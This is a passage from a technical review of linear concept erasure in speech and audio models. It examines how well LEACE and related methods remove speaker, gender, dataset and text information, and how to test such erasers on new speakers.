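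*Universal Speech Content Factorization* (Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate matrix for each speaker with a single linear map from WavLM frames to content, fitted on 40 speakers. In a test of recognising new speakers from frames of the same phone, the map raised the equal error rate from 21.8% to 36.4%, while the error rate for recognising phones stayed at about 11.5%. The map therefore removes a good deal of speaker information from people it was not fitted on, but the equal error rate is still well below the 50% expected by chance. Because the map fits the shared content only approximately, it does not guarantee equal speaker means even for the 40 speakers it was fitted on.

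### Dataset bias in music embeddings

Outside speech, Wang, Richard and McFee (2023), in *Transfer Learning and Bias Correction with Pre-trained Audio Embeddings*, tried to remove information about which dataset a clip came from from its embedding. Their task was to recognise ten instruments in two collections. IRMAS has 6,705 three-second clips, each labelled with its most prominent instrument. OpenMIC has 20,000 ten-second clips, with labels marking instruments as present or absent. For each clip, they averaged the frame embeddings from one of three networks, VGGish (128 numbers per frame), OpenL3 (512) or YAMNet (1,024), and trained a logistic regression for each instrument.

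The classifiers transferred poorly between datasets. With OpenL3, their average AUROC on IRMAS was 0.933 when they were trained on IRMAS and 0.806 when they were trained on OpenMIC. The drop was largest for organs, perhaps because the organ clips in IRMAS are pop, rock and jazz, where electric organs are common, while OpenMIC has many classical recordings.

The correction starts with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the direction w that best separates the two datasets relative to the spread within each. With w scaled to length one, each embedding x becomes

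x′ = (I − wwᵀ)x.

The correction uses only the dataset each clip belongs to and needs no instrument labels. Wang and colleagues also tried two variants. One computes w separately for each instrument, and the other finds one direction for each of four genres and removes all four.

This projection generally fails the null-space condition. LDA's direction w is proportional to Σxx⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the two datasets' means. The correction is therefore the same projection as the first round of INLP with linear regression, which leaves the means unequal unless w and δ are parallel.

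In the four-point example used earlier for LEACE, suppose z = 1 marks one dataset and z = −1 the other. Their means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and w is (−1, 1)/√2. Projecting out w moves the means to (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), which reduces the distance between them from 2 to about 1.41. A new linear classifier can still use the remaining difference to tell the datasets apart.

The gains were small. The largest gain from a linear version was with OpenL3, using training clips from IRMAS and test clips from OpenMIC, where AUROC rose from 0.801 to 0.806. The linear corrections barely changed the results for YAMNet, and in some cases made them slightly worse.

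The nonlinear version first passes each embedding through random Fourier features, a fixed set of random wave functions. Weighted sums of these features approximate a classifier based on distances between clips. Wang and colleagues used four times as many features as the embedding had components, then applied the same LDA projection to them. For OpenL3, again from IRMAS to OpenMIC, AUROC rose from 0.801 to 0.818. The new features alone raised it to 0.812, so the projection accounts for only about a third of the gain. In the opposite direction, the nonlinear version did worse than the original embedding.

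An incomplete projection is only one possible reason for the modest results. Wang and colleagues had between 177 and 578 training clips per instrument, often fewer than the embedding has components, which makes w hard to estimate. The two collections' labels also differ in meaning, since IRMAS labels identify only the most prominent instrument, and even perfect erasure from the embeddings would not remove that difference.

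## LEACE inside speech models: gender, text and timing, 2024 to 2026

The audio methods described so far mostly edit embeddings that a model has finished computing. LEACE can also edit a model's internal representations while it is running, so that later layers receive only what remains. Researchers have used this to test whether speech recognisers rely on information about gender and whether language models that accept speech first turn it into text.

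### Gender in two speech recognisers

Krishnan and colleagues studied versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT fine-tuned for speech recognition. They used recordings from LibriSpeech and from TIMIT, a corpus of short sentences read by speakers of American English, and tested on speakers who were not in the fitting data. They followed the concept-scrubbing procedure, fitting an eraser on the frames at each layer with the speaker's gender as the label, and each eraser removed one direction.

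To check the erasure, they averaged the frames of each recording and trained linear probes on these pooled embeddings, both at the input of each layer, just after the edit, and at its output. At the inputs, the probes performed at chance. The theorem does not guarantee this for new speakers, but gender is an easier case than speaker identity because the fitting data includes many other voices of a new speaker's gender, even though it lacks that speaker's own voice.

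Linear probes could detect gender again at the outputs of the early layers. The edit had left nonlinear traces of gender in the inputs, which an MLP probe (a small neural network) could detect but linear probes could not. A Transformer layer can turn such traces back into a difference between class means, which linear probes can detect, as in the earlier example with nouns and verbs.

The last two layers did not restore gender information in this way. Krishnan and colleagues found that gender information in the final layers is concentrated in the first and last frames of a recording, which they say makes it easier to erase. Most frames therefore contain little gender information for a layer to recover.

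Averaging frames may also hide some of what is left. A ten-second recording has about 500 frames, so the first and last together contribute about 0.4% of the pooled embedding. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, compared a linear probe on averaged frames with a probe that learns how much weight to give each frame. Across three sets of embeddings from speech translation models, the average F1 score for gender was 76.2 with averaging and 85.8 with learned weights. When they probed single frames at five positions in the recording, the first position always gave the best result.

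Some of that gap may come from the second probe being more powerful, since it involves computing the weights nonlinearly. Even so, a pooled probe at chance level is weak evidence that gender information is gone from every frame. Probing the first and last frames separately would be a stricter test of the final layers.

### The effect on word error rates

Krishnan and colleagues then measured how well the scrubbed models transcribed speech:

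| Word error rate | TIMIT, original | TIMIT, gender erased | LibriSpeech, original | LibriSpeech, gender erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 23.96% | 24.18% | 2.76% | 2.77% |
| HuBERT | 19.23% | 21.57% | 2.07% | 2.90% |

They concluded that erasing gender has minimal impact on recognition. That is fair for wav2vec 2.0 but less so for HuBERT. On LibriSpeech, HuBERT's error rate rose by 40% in relative terms, or about one extra error in every 120 words. It made fewer errors than wav2vec 2.0 before erasure and slightly more afterwards. On TIMIT, HuBERT's error rate rose by 12%.

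The erased direction may also carry phonetic information, as the gender directions did in the older model that Liu and colleagues studied, so the increase does not prove that HuBERT uses gender to recognise words. A random edit matched in energy, like the one used on BERT, would at least show whether the size of the edit explains the increase.

The tiny change in wav2vec 2.0 shows that it can transcribe almost as well without a linear trace of gender at the input of each layer. It does not prove that the model ignores gender, because the early layers could recover gender from the nonlinear traces and use it before the next eraser acted.

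### Whether less gender information means less bias

An overall error rate can stay the same while errors shift from one group of speakers to another, so anyone who erases gender to make a recogniser fairer needs to compare error rates for women and men. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) made this comparison for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, without erasing anything. The more easily a probe could extract gender from Whisper's embeddings, the lower the gap between female and male error rates. The paper mentions erasure as a possible way to reduce disparities, but this correlation gives little reason to expect it to help.

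Speech translation shows more clearly why a model might need the information. The English sentence "I was born in Paris" does not reveal the speaker's gender, but French requires "née" for a woman and "né" for a man. Fucci and colleagues tested three systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian, looking only at words that refer to the speaker. Averaged over the three languages, the results were:

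| System | F1 of gender probe | Correct feminine forms | Correct masculine forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 94.6 | 78.5% | 92.3% |
| ZeroSwot | 61.4 | 50.7% | 74.9% |
| SeamlessM4T | 54.0 | 14.3% | 90.3% |

The first system was trained directly on speech translation. The other two, ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T, attach a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, which compresses the speech embeddings and converts them into a form the text model can use. Before the adapter, the probe's average F1 was 89.6 for ZeroSwot and 68.5 for SeamlessM4T. The adapters removed much of the gender information, although they were not designed to. Without that information, the systems tended to default to masculine forms.

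Probe scores correlated almost perfectly with correct gender (R² = 0.99), but the nine data points come from only three systems, which differ in many other ways. The encoder-decoder also sometimes chose a masculine form when the probe had correctly identified a woman, for example for "goalkeeper". An erasure experiment on that system would test more directly whether removing gender causes masculine defaults. Fucci and colleagues also point out that inferring gender from a voice conflicts with established ethical principles, so more accurate endings do not always justify keeping the information.

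### Language models that listen

A speech language model connects an audio encoder to a large language model, so a user can speak a question and receive a written answer. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024) describes one such model, which can respond to spoken instructions and to other sounds in the same recording. The alternative is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser produces a transcript and a text model answers it. A transcript loses tone of voice, so a model that works directly from audio should have an advantage when tone matters.

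*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested whether speech language models work differently from cascades. One test compared their answers using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two systems always agree. Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama-3.1-8B, reached a kappa of 0.93 on news topics against a cascade of Whisper and the same Llama model. When both chose the wrong topic, they chose the same one 96% of the time.

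Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with a kappa of 0.54 on sentiment. Billa attributes this to Qwen2-Audio's architecture. However, the cascade used Qwen2-7B, while *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) lists the older Qwen-7B as the language model inside Qwen2-Audio. If that is right, some of the disagreement may come from the different language models.

Billa also looked for a transcript inside the models using the logit lens, which applies a model's final output layer to embeddings from earlier layers to see which words they would produce. In the last layer of Ultravox, 34% of the resulting tokens appeared in the true transcript. In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23% a few layers before the end. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found similar internal transcription in other speech models, but cautions that decoding text from a layer does not show that the model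 uses that text.

To test how much this text could explain, Billa gave the words decoded from Ultravox's last layer to a separate copy of Llama. That copy agreed with Ultravox at a kappa of 0.94 on news topics but only 0.14 on sentiment. A few words such as "football" and "stocks" are enough to identify a topic, while a lost "not" can reverse the sentiment. Ultravox was 84% accurate on sentiment in this test, so it must have access to more than the words the logit lens recovered.

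### What happens when LEACE removes text

Billa used LEACE to test whether the models depend on this internal text. The erasers differed in the labels used to fit them:

- The first word of the utterance, with 159 label columns. Billa calls this text erasure.
- The character spoken in each frame, as predicted by a trained probe, with 49 classes.
- The number of times each character occurs in the utterance, with 48 columns.
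- Pitch and energy, which are two numbers.

A control removed 159 random directions. Each edit acted at nine layers simultaneously, from the first to the last, and continued while the model generated its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with Ultravox first and Qwen2-Audio second:

| Information erased | News topic | Sentiment | Common sense | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 / 80.6 | 86.1 / 83.0 | 70.4 / 63.6 | 40.8 / 43.5 |
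| First word | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Character in each frame | 9.0 / 0.0 | 63.8 / 0.0 | 44.9 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| Character counts | 5.9 / 20.1 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 19.6 / 6.5 | 3.1 / 4.1 |
| Pitch and energy | 70.0 / 75.1 | 70.4 / 79.1 | 50.8 / 57.1 | 37.7 / 25.5 |
| Random directions | 78.9 / 74.0 | 84.6 / 79.5 | 58.6 / 51.0 | 18.9 / 19.1 |
| Expected from random guessing | 25 | 50 | 20 | 14 |

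Erasing the first-word labels reduced both models' accuracy to almost zero on every task. Random erasure did little harm on topics and sentiment, but it lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on common-sense questions and by more than half on emotion. Billa concludes that the text-predictive directions are causally necessary.

Erasing the character in each frame destroyed Qwen2-Audio's performance but left Ultravox with 63.8% on sentiment. Billa attributes the difference to how well the probe could decode characters. At the first layer, it decoded about half of the text correctly in Qwen2-Audio and 3% in Ultravox. The eraser's labels came from the probe's predictions, so in Ultravox they were mostly wrong and LEACE could not use them to remove the text.

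### Why zero accuracy is hard to interpret

A model that had lost all knowledge of what a speaker said could still guess at random and be right about half the time on sentiment. An accuracy of 0% therefore most likely means that the model stopped producing usable answers. Only two of the text-erasure results are clearly better than random guessing, both for Ultravox after the removal of frame-level characters.

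The edit may have damaged the model's text generation as well as its speech processing. The erasers acted on every forward pass, so they also changed the embeddings of words the model was generating. A language model presumably needs directions that predict words to write an answer, whether the question was spoken or typed. If the erasers also ruined its answers to typed questions, the collapse would be weak evidence about how it processes speech. Restricting the edit to the audio positions would help separate the two kinds of damage.

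The usual LEACE formula leaves the mean of the embeddings unchanged. In Billa's experiments this mean came from audio, and applying it to generated text made the models collapse, which is direct evidence that generation is fragile. Billa therefore left out the mean correction. Without it, the concept stays linearly guarded on the fitting data, but the edit shifts the average embedding and is no longer the smallest possible.

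*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a related problem with removing a model's input features. Replacing them with zero, their mean or noise can create inputs unlike any in the training data, so a feature's measured importance may reflect how the model behaves on those unfamiliar inputs. Editing embeddings at nine layers could cause a similar problem.

The random control rules out some of these concerns, but like the one for LLaMA, it does not match the size of the edit. The models' embeddings have about 4,096 components, so 159 random directions contain only around 4% of the variance on average. The effect of random erasure can also vary widely by task. When *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed 256 random directions from the 768-component layers of a small text model, performance fell by 2% on a parity task and by 42% on a task with nested brackets.

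The first-word label is also a rough proxy for text. Billa used 1,000 utterances to study the models' internal embeddings. If the erasers were fitted on the same set, each of the 159 first words had about six utterances on average. A mean over so few utterances also reflects their topics, lengths and other accidental features. LEACE removes all differences between these means, whether or not they come from the first word.

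The experiment shows that the erased directions contain something both models depend on to answer, and that deleting an equal number of random directions does not have the same effect. To test whether this is an internal transcript, the experimenter could restore the missing information, as in the selectivity test that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used on BERT, by adding the correct transcript to the prompt with the erasers still active. If accuracy stayed at zero, the edit must have broken something besides access to the spoken words.

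### Pitch and energy

Erasing pitch and energy, which take up at most two directions per layer, lowered Ultravox's scores by 13 percentage points on news topics and 20 on common-sense questions, although both tasks depend only on words. Removing 159 random directions lowered the scores less.

In Qwen2-Audio, the acoustic eraser also damaged text information. A probe's ability to decode characters, scored from 0 to 1, fell most at layer 8, by 0.25 from 0.49. This is interference, meaning that erasing one concept harms information about another. Billa concludes that acoustic and text information share directions in this model. In Ultravox, the score changed by less than 0.03, but in the early layers it was already close to zero and had little room to fall.

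Comparing the two models suggests that damage to text does not account for the loss of accuracy. Qwen2-Audio's text was damaged more, but it lost only 4 to 7 percentage points on the three tasks that depend on words, while Ultravox lost 13 to 20. Billa used synthetic voices for these tasks and suggests that the eraser may have removed artefacts of the speech synthesis. That would help explain why Ultravox lost only 3 points on emotion, where the recordings came from real actors.

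Billa takes this last result as evidence that Ultravox retains acoustic information but hardly uses it. The result is weak evidence on its own, because random erasure lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotion by 22 points, seven times as much as acoustic erasure. Billa advises caution in interpreting the emotion results. Pitch and energy are also only part of what makes a voice sound angry or sad.

Experiments with other methods support the same conclusion. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested emotion recognition in five systems on two sets of recordings. The systems' own answers were 47.4% accurate on average, while a linear probe on the embedding from which the model produces its answer reached 75.2%. Some of the directions that predicted emotion lay outside those that directly set the scores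 of the answer options. Peng and Nuchged replaced the embedding's components along these outside directions with those from a recording of the same speaker saying the same words with a different emotion. This usually had little effect on the answer.

A replacement taken from a real recording probably disturbs a model less than an erasure, so a small effect is easier to interpret. A replacement also tests only the directions the researchers selected. Another study, *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026), added a direction associated with a particular emotion or intonation to the embedding at one layer. The models' answers shifted as predicted, so the models can respond to such information when it is strong enough.

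### Using the erased part to study word timing

Researchers can also study the part of the embedding that LEACE erases, which the experiments above discard. LEACE subtracts W⁺QW(x − E[X]) from each embedding, and the directions in which this term can vary form a subspace associated with the concept. Naowarat and colleagues used BERT embeddings of biographies to test how much information about the concept such subspaces contain. A linear probe restricted to LEACE's gender subspace predicted gender as well as a probe with access to the whole embedding, and the same held for profession.

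A subspace found in this way is not unique. The weights of an ordinary linear classifier defined a different subspace that predicted the concepts equally well, although much of the information also remained outside it. The geometry of any single subspace may therefore not be the way a model represents a concept.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, used LEACE to study how HuBERT represents time within a word. They built on a neuroscience finding that averaged brain recordings of people listening to speech trace a near-circle from the start of a word to its end. HuBERT's embeddings behaved similarly. The angle around the circle shows how much of the word has passed.

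They first looked for the circle with CPCA, the method based on class averages and PCA that Liu and colleagues had used for speakers. They grouped words by duration, and within each group they averaged all the first frames, all the second frames and so on. They then kept the two directions along which these averages varied most. Near-circles appeared in all ten trained speech models they examined, including wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and Whisper.

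Averages could form a circle even if individual words did not. To test this, they used the circle to find word boundaries in continuous speech, with a method called Rotary Segmentation:

1. Project each frame of HuBERT's ninth layer onto the two-dimensional timing subspace.
2. Measure the angle between each frame and the first frame of the recording.
3. Smooth these angles over time and mark a word boundary wherever the angle reaches a sufficiently low minimum, which indicates a completed rotation.

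They estimated the subspace from ten hours of LibriSpeech with known word boundaries, using either CPCA or LEACE. For LEACE, the labels gave each frame's position within its word. A single number for elapsed time would yield only one direction, so finding a two-dimensional subspace requires several label columns, such as one for each time step. Unlike CPCA, LEACE whitens the embeddings first, which reduces the influence of high-variance directions and makes timing differences clearer.

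On the easier LibriSpeech test set, a boundary counted as correct if it was within 20 milliseconds of the true one. A word counted only if both its boundaries were correct:

| Method | F1 for boundaries | F1 for whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between neighbouring frames | 43.9% | 16.9% |
| Rotation, CPCA subspace | 48.0% | 19.7% |
| Rotation, LEACE subspace | 64.3% | 39.8% |

The first method needs no labels, so part of the gap between it and LEACE comes from supervision. But CPCA, like LEACE, uses known word boundaries, and LEACE still scored 16 percentage points higher on the boundary measure. The choice of subspace matters for individual words, even when the averages look circular with both methods.

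Most English words in running speech have one syllable, so a method that tracked syllables could also appear to track words. Naowarat and colleagues therefore compared their method with perfect syllable boundaries on the development set. The syllable boundaries scored 85.5% as word boundaries, but there were 34% too many, while the LEACE method marked about 5% too few. The LEACE method also had a higher F1 score on longer words. The result depended partly on ignoring shallow minima. When the researchers kept these, the method marked 29% too many boundaries, perhaps because some of the minima fall between syllables.

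When the researchers averaged over words, a version of HuBERT with random weights showed a flatter but still roughly circular path. But its boundary score on the development set with LEACE was only 16.5%, compared with 66.0% for the trained model. LEACE also works from averages, so a clear pattern in the subspace it finds may not hold for individual recordings.

The segmentation experiment shows that two dimensions contain a good deal of information about word timing, but it does not test whether HuBERT uses them. Deleting those two dimensions might not leave timing linearly guarded, because the means of different time steps may also differ along other directions. Testing whether HuBERT depends on word timing would require removing the whole subspace that LEACE identifies and measuring what the later layers can no longer do.

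## Testing erasure on new recordings and new speakers

Developers who fit an eraser usually want to apply it to future recordings, often of people who were not in the fitting data. The theorem behind LEACE does not cover such recordings. In May 2026, Naowarat and colleagues tested linear erasers on HuBERT representations of new speakers. After LEACE removed the speaker directions, a linear probe still identified new speakers from a single frame more than half the time.

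### Why a probe trained on the fitting data proves nothing

LEACE makes the class means of its fitting data equal, so the best logistic regression on those data has weights of zero. This regression scores at chance no matter how much information about the concept remains.

He and colleagues erased attributes such as high cheekbones from embeddings of face photographs. A linear probe trained and scored on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (chance level) for every attribute and all four image models. Linear probes trained on photographs of other people averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces.

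Testing the first kind of probe on new recordings would not help either. Its weights are zero, so it makes the same prediction for every recording, even if the speakers' means are far apart in the new ones. The eraser and the probe therefore need different training data.

Naowarat and colleagues note that earlier work, including *LEACE*, often used the same data to fit and evaluate the erasure. They repeated the experiment on BERT embeddings of biographies with separate sets and found that even a concept with two classes, gender, can remain partly predictable on new data. After LEACE, a linear probe predicted gender with 58.6% accuracy, compared with 99.1% before erasure and 53.5% from always guessing the majority class. With a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, accuracy after erasure was 68.5%.

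Some leakage is unavoidable because LEACE removes an estimated difference between class means, and the estimate contains sampling error. He et al. show that, for a concept that is easy to detect, the remaining difference depends on the number of embedding components d and the number of fitting examples n, not on how strong the concept was. In whitened coordinates, with two classes of n/2 examples each, every component of the estimated difference has an error variance of about 4/n. Nearly all of this error is perpendicular to the direction that LEACE removes, so the squared distance between the true class means after erasure is roughly 4d/n.

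For 768 components and 100,000 independent examples, that is about 0.03. If the classes are normally distributed, the best linear probe would have an AUROC of about 0.55. With 1,000 examples, its AUROC would be about 0.89.

Frames of speech are far from independent. Five hours of audio contain about 900,000 HuBERT frames, but if they come from 20 women and 20 men, the estimated gender difference depends on only 20 voices per gender. The number of speakers is therefore probably a better guide to the sample size n for gender than the number of frames.

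### Three data sets and four measures

Naowarat and colleagues divide the data into three separate sets. They fit the eraser on one, train the probes on another and report the probes' scores on the third. This design tests whether the eraser works beyond its fitting data and whether the probes work beyond their training data.

Each eraser they study deletes a subspace, which splits the embedding into a deleted part and a remainder. They train linear probes on both parts, for the erased concept and for another concept that should survive:

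| Measure | Where the probe looks | What it predicts | Score | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Deleted part | Erased concept | Accuracy | As high as with the full embedding |
| Leakage | Remainder | Erased concept | Accuracy | Chance |
| Purity | Deleted part | Other concept | Error rate | As high as guessing |
| Interference | Remainder | Other concept | Error rate | As low as with the full embedding |

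Retention and leakage measure containment, or how completely the subspace captures the concept. Purity and interference measure disentanglement, or how separate the subspace is from other information. Someone who only wants to erase a concept needs to measure leakage and interference. Retention and purity are useful for studying the deleted part, as in the work on word timing.

Interference can differ greatly depending on which of two concepts is erased. In the biographies, removing gender with LEACE raised the error on profession from 25.3% to 26.5%, while removing profession raised the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. LEACE deletes up to 27 directions to remove the 28 professions but only one to remove gender, so removing profession is more likely to delete information about the other concept.

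All four scores should be compared with the full embedding's score. If a probe could hardly detect the concept before erasure, leakage will be low whatever the eraser does. Naowarat and colleagues also warn against comparing raw scores between models or between concepts with very different numbers of classes.

### Speakers and phones in HuBERT

The speech experiment used frame embeddings from layer 11 of the smaller version of HuBERT, a layer that works well for phone recognition. The erasers were fitted on five hours of LibriSpeech from 40 speakers. Forty other speakers provided 240 minutes of speech to train the probes and 100 minutes to test them. The same 39 phones occur in all three sets.

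They compared five ways of finding the subspace to delete. Multinomial logistic regression (MLR) uses the weights of a linear classifier, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for directions that separate the classes well relative to the spread within them. CPCA, the method based on class averages, and the covariance method (COV), which follows SAL, both use orthogonal projections. The fifth method is LEACE. As a baseline, they also deleted random subspaces. All scores below are percentages:

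| Method | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Speaker purity | Interference with phones | Phone retention | Phone leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 | 57.9 | 87.6 |
| MLR | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| LDA | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 | 12.4 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| CPCA | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 12.5 | 76.6 | 29.6 |
| COV | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 | 76.6 | 29.6 |
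| LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 | 82.6 | 29.6 |
| Ideal | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 | 87.8 | 7.8 |

LEACE did best overall, but speaker leakage was still 54.4%, compared with 79.9% for the full embedding and 2.7% for guessing. A probe given only the deleted part identified the speaker correctly in 48.9% of frames, so the new speakers were easier to identify from what remained than from what LEACE had deleted.

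Random deletion left speaker accuracy at 77.4%, so LEACE did target directions that matter for identifying new speakers. LEACE raised the phone error rate only slightly, from 12.2% to 12.5%. Liu and colleagues also found that removing speaker directions leaves phone information nearly intact.

The nearly identical leakage of CPCA, COV and LEACE follows from the equivalence that Holstege and colleagues proved for newly trained linear classifiers. LEACE does better only on retention and purity, which concern the deleted part, so it has no advantage over CPCA for hiding speakers from new linear probes.

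A phone probe that used only the directions CPCA deleted as speaker information was right 61.3% of the time, yet deleting those directions hardly affected phone recognition from the rest of the representation. This suggests that HuBERT stores much of its phone information redundantly, so a low interference score does not mean that the deleted part contained only speaker information.

Naowarat and colleagues found no layer in which fitting LEACE on 40 speakers was enough to capture speaker information well. In the early layers of HuBERT, LEACE's speaker subspace had higher retention but also much higher leakage. Both were lower in the middle layers. Erasing speaker information interfered little with phone information at any layer.

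The probes used one frame at a time, so the scores probably understate how easily someone could identify a speaker from a whole recording. If the mean of a speaker's frames differed from the overall mean by 0.1 standard deviations along some direction after erasure, averaging 500 independent frames would shrink the spread by a factor of about 22, so the same offset would equal 2.2 standard deviations. Real frames are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but a ten-second recording should still reveal more about the speaker than a single frame does.

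### Why speakers are harder than phones

Phones leaked too, even though the eraser was fitted on all 39 of them. Phone leakage was 29.6%, against a chance level of 7.8%. The fitting and probe data came from different speakers, who do not produce each phone in exactly the same way. LEACE left 27% of the probe's advantage over guessing for phones and 67% for speakers. The comparison is reasonable because the two concepts have almost the same number of classes.

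English has a fixed set of phones, so new recordings will contain the same 39 phones used to fit the eraser. But they can also contain any number of new speakers, whose voices can differ from the average along directions in which the speakers used for fitting hardly varied.

Suppose, for example, that voices vary independently and equally along 200 directions. Forty fitted speakers define at most 39 directions, so deleting those would remove on average about a fifth of the variation among new speakers. Real voices vary much more along some directions than others, which helps because the fitted speakers are likely to reveal the largest ones. The small directions still matter, because a linear probe can give a large weight to a component with little variance. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other open-ended concepts, such as facial identity.

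To test whether the change of speakers caused the leakage, the researchers fitted LEACE on the same data they used to train the probe. Leakage fell to 2.7%, exactly chance. The theorem guarantees this score on any test data, because the probe's optimal weights are zero when the eraser and probe are fitted on the same data. The researchers interpret the drop as evidence that the original eraser had overfitted to its 40 speakers, but the result confirms only that the eraser satisfies the theorem and does not isolate the effect of changing speakers.

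That would require three separate sets of recordings from the same speakers. A call centre with a fixed staff, for example, could fit an eraser on last month's calls, train a probe on this month's and test it on next month's. Liu and colleagues came closer to this in their test on known speakers, but they had also used the test recordings to find the speaker directions. In that test, the probe was still right 17.7% of the time on CPC-big.

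### More speakers and more directions

Naowarat and colleagues then fitted LEACE on 1,172 speakers, about 29 times as many as before, while still deleting only 40 directions. Speaker leakage fell from 54.4% to 39.7%. This modest gain suggests that 40 directions are too few for any set of speakers.

Deleting more directions lowered leakage further. As with SAL, a developer can choose how many directions to remove, though LEACE ranks them after whitening. With the same 1,172 speakers, the results were:

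| Directions deleted (of 768) | Speaker leakage | Phone error in the remainder | Phone error in the deleted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% | 89.0% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% | 83.9% |
| 200 | 15.4% | 13.2% | 73.5% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| 400 | 8.7% | 15.2% | 44.9% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% | 30.2% |
| 600 | 5.3% | 21.3% | 19.0% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% | 13.9% |
| 768 | 2.7% | 92.1% | 12.2% |

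Erasing the first few hundred directions raises the phone error only slightly. Increasing the number erased from 40 to 200 removes more than half of the remaining leakage and adds less than one percentage point to the phone error. Increasing it from 500 to 700 lowers leakage by only 3.2 points but more than doubles the phone error.

Erasing 500 directions raises the phone error from 12.2% to 17.1%, so the probe makes about 40% more mistakes. Naowarat and colleagues describe interference as low up to this point, but a developer who needs accurate transcripts might stop at 200 directions, where a probe can still identify which of 40 new speakers is talking from a single frame 15% of the time.

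The study reports no random baseline for these larger deletions. Deleting 500 random directions would also make speakers harder to identify, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement comes from choosing the right directions and how much from having fewer dimensions left.

### When LEACE deletes the whole embedding

Fitting on more speakers makes the eraser more general, but exact LEACE replaces every embedding with the overall mean once the speaker means differ in every direction. This is almost certain with 1,172 speakers and the smaller HuBERT's 768-component embeddings.

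In the two-speaker example, speaker A's centre is (3, 2) and speaker B's is (1, 1), so removing one direction makes the two centres equal and leaves the dots on a line. Suppose a third speaker, C, has a centre at (2, 1.6), just 0.1 above the midpoint between A and B. Removing the direction from B to A leaves C's centre slightly apart from the other two, so exact erasure has to remove a second direction. A plane has only two dimensions, so every dot then ends up at the overall mean, which is about (2, 1.53) if the three speakers are equally common.

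The last row of the table above shows the result for HuBERT. The speaker probe is at chance, but so is the phone probe, because nothing distinguishes one frame from another any longer.

More recordings per speaker would not reliably prevent this, because estimation errors alone make the speaker means differ slightly in every direction.

Deleting a limited number of directions avoids the collapse but gives up the guarantee, even for the speakers used in fitting. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* instead removes every component whose correlation with the matching part of the concept is above a threshold. In its example of an embedding that exact LEACE maps to zero, the four components have correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, so a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes only the first two. The method deliberately keeps weakly related information because it is meant to find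 signals that experts have overlooked, but this could be a problem for privacy.

A developer could also fit LEACE on a numerical description of each voice instead of one label per speaker. With the 128 numbers that Eta-WavLM uses, LEACE would delete at most 128 directions, no matter how many speakers were in the data. As with Eta-WavLM, the guarantee would cover those numbers and not speaker identity, so the eraser would need the same tests on new speakers.

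### The 2023 claim about unseen speakers

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their approach "generalizes and can be used to remove information of unseen speakers". In their test on CPC-big, they removed 57 directions, which accounted for 98% of the variance among the averages of the speakers used for fitting. A probe still identified new speakers with 34.5% accuracy after the removal.

The HuBERT results are similar, although the models differ. With 1,172 fitting speakers, leakage was 39.7% after deleting 40 directions and 23.8% after deleting 100, so the 34.5% leakage with 57 directions falls between these results. The two studies disagree more about what counts as removal than about the measurements. Both show that a fixed linear edit can greatly reduce speaker information for new people, but not that it can remove that information while leaving the phones intact.

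The 2023 claim is better supported for phone discrimination, which also improved on another 40 speakers. Liu and colleagues did not report how well a probe could identify those speakers.

### A test procedure for an audio eraser

The right way to split the data depends on the concept. Grundhuber and Habets (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction*, studied an audio codec, a network that compresses sound into vectors and turns them back into sound. The codec was trained to put speech in one half of each vector and room acoustics in the other. To test for room information, they trained probes to predict quantities such as reverberation time, and no speaker or room appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. To test for speaker identity, they used 100 speakers who appeared in all three sets, because a classifier can't identify a speaker who wasn't in its training data.

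A probe could still predict reverberation time from the speech half, with a correlation above 0.75 between its predictions and the true values. In one version of the codec, a probe also identified the speaker from the acoustic half with 26.3% accuracy, compared with 83.1% from the speech half. The 26.3% accuracy is well above chance for 100 speakers, although Grundhuber and Habets consider speaker identity effectively confined to the speech half.

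Sound quality did not reveal these problems. One version of the codec produced speech of competitive quality even though there was no detectable separation between its two halves. This is possible because a decoder can produce good speech without using the unwanted information still in the vector. Likewise, a good transcript or a natural-sounding voice after erasure is no evidence that the concept is gone.

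The following procedure combines these lessons for an eraser meant for new speakers:

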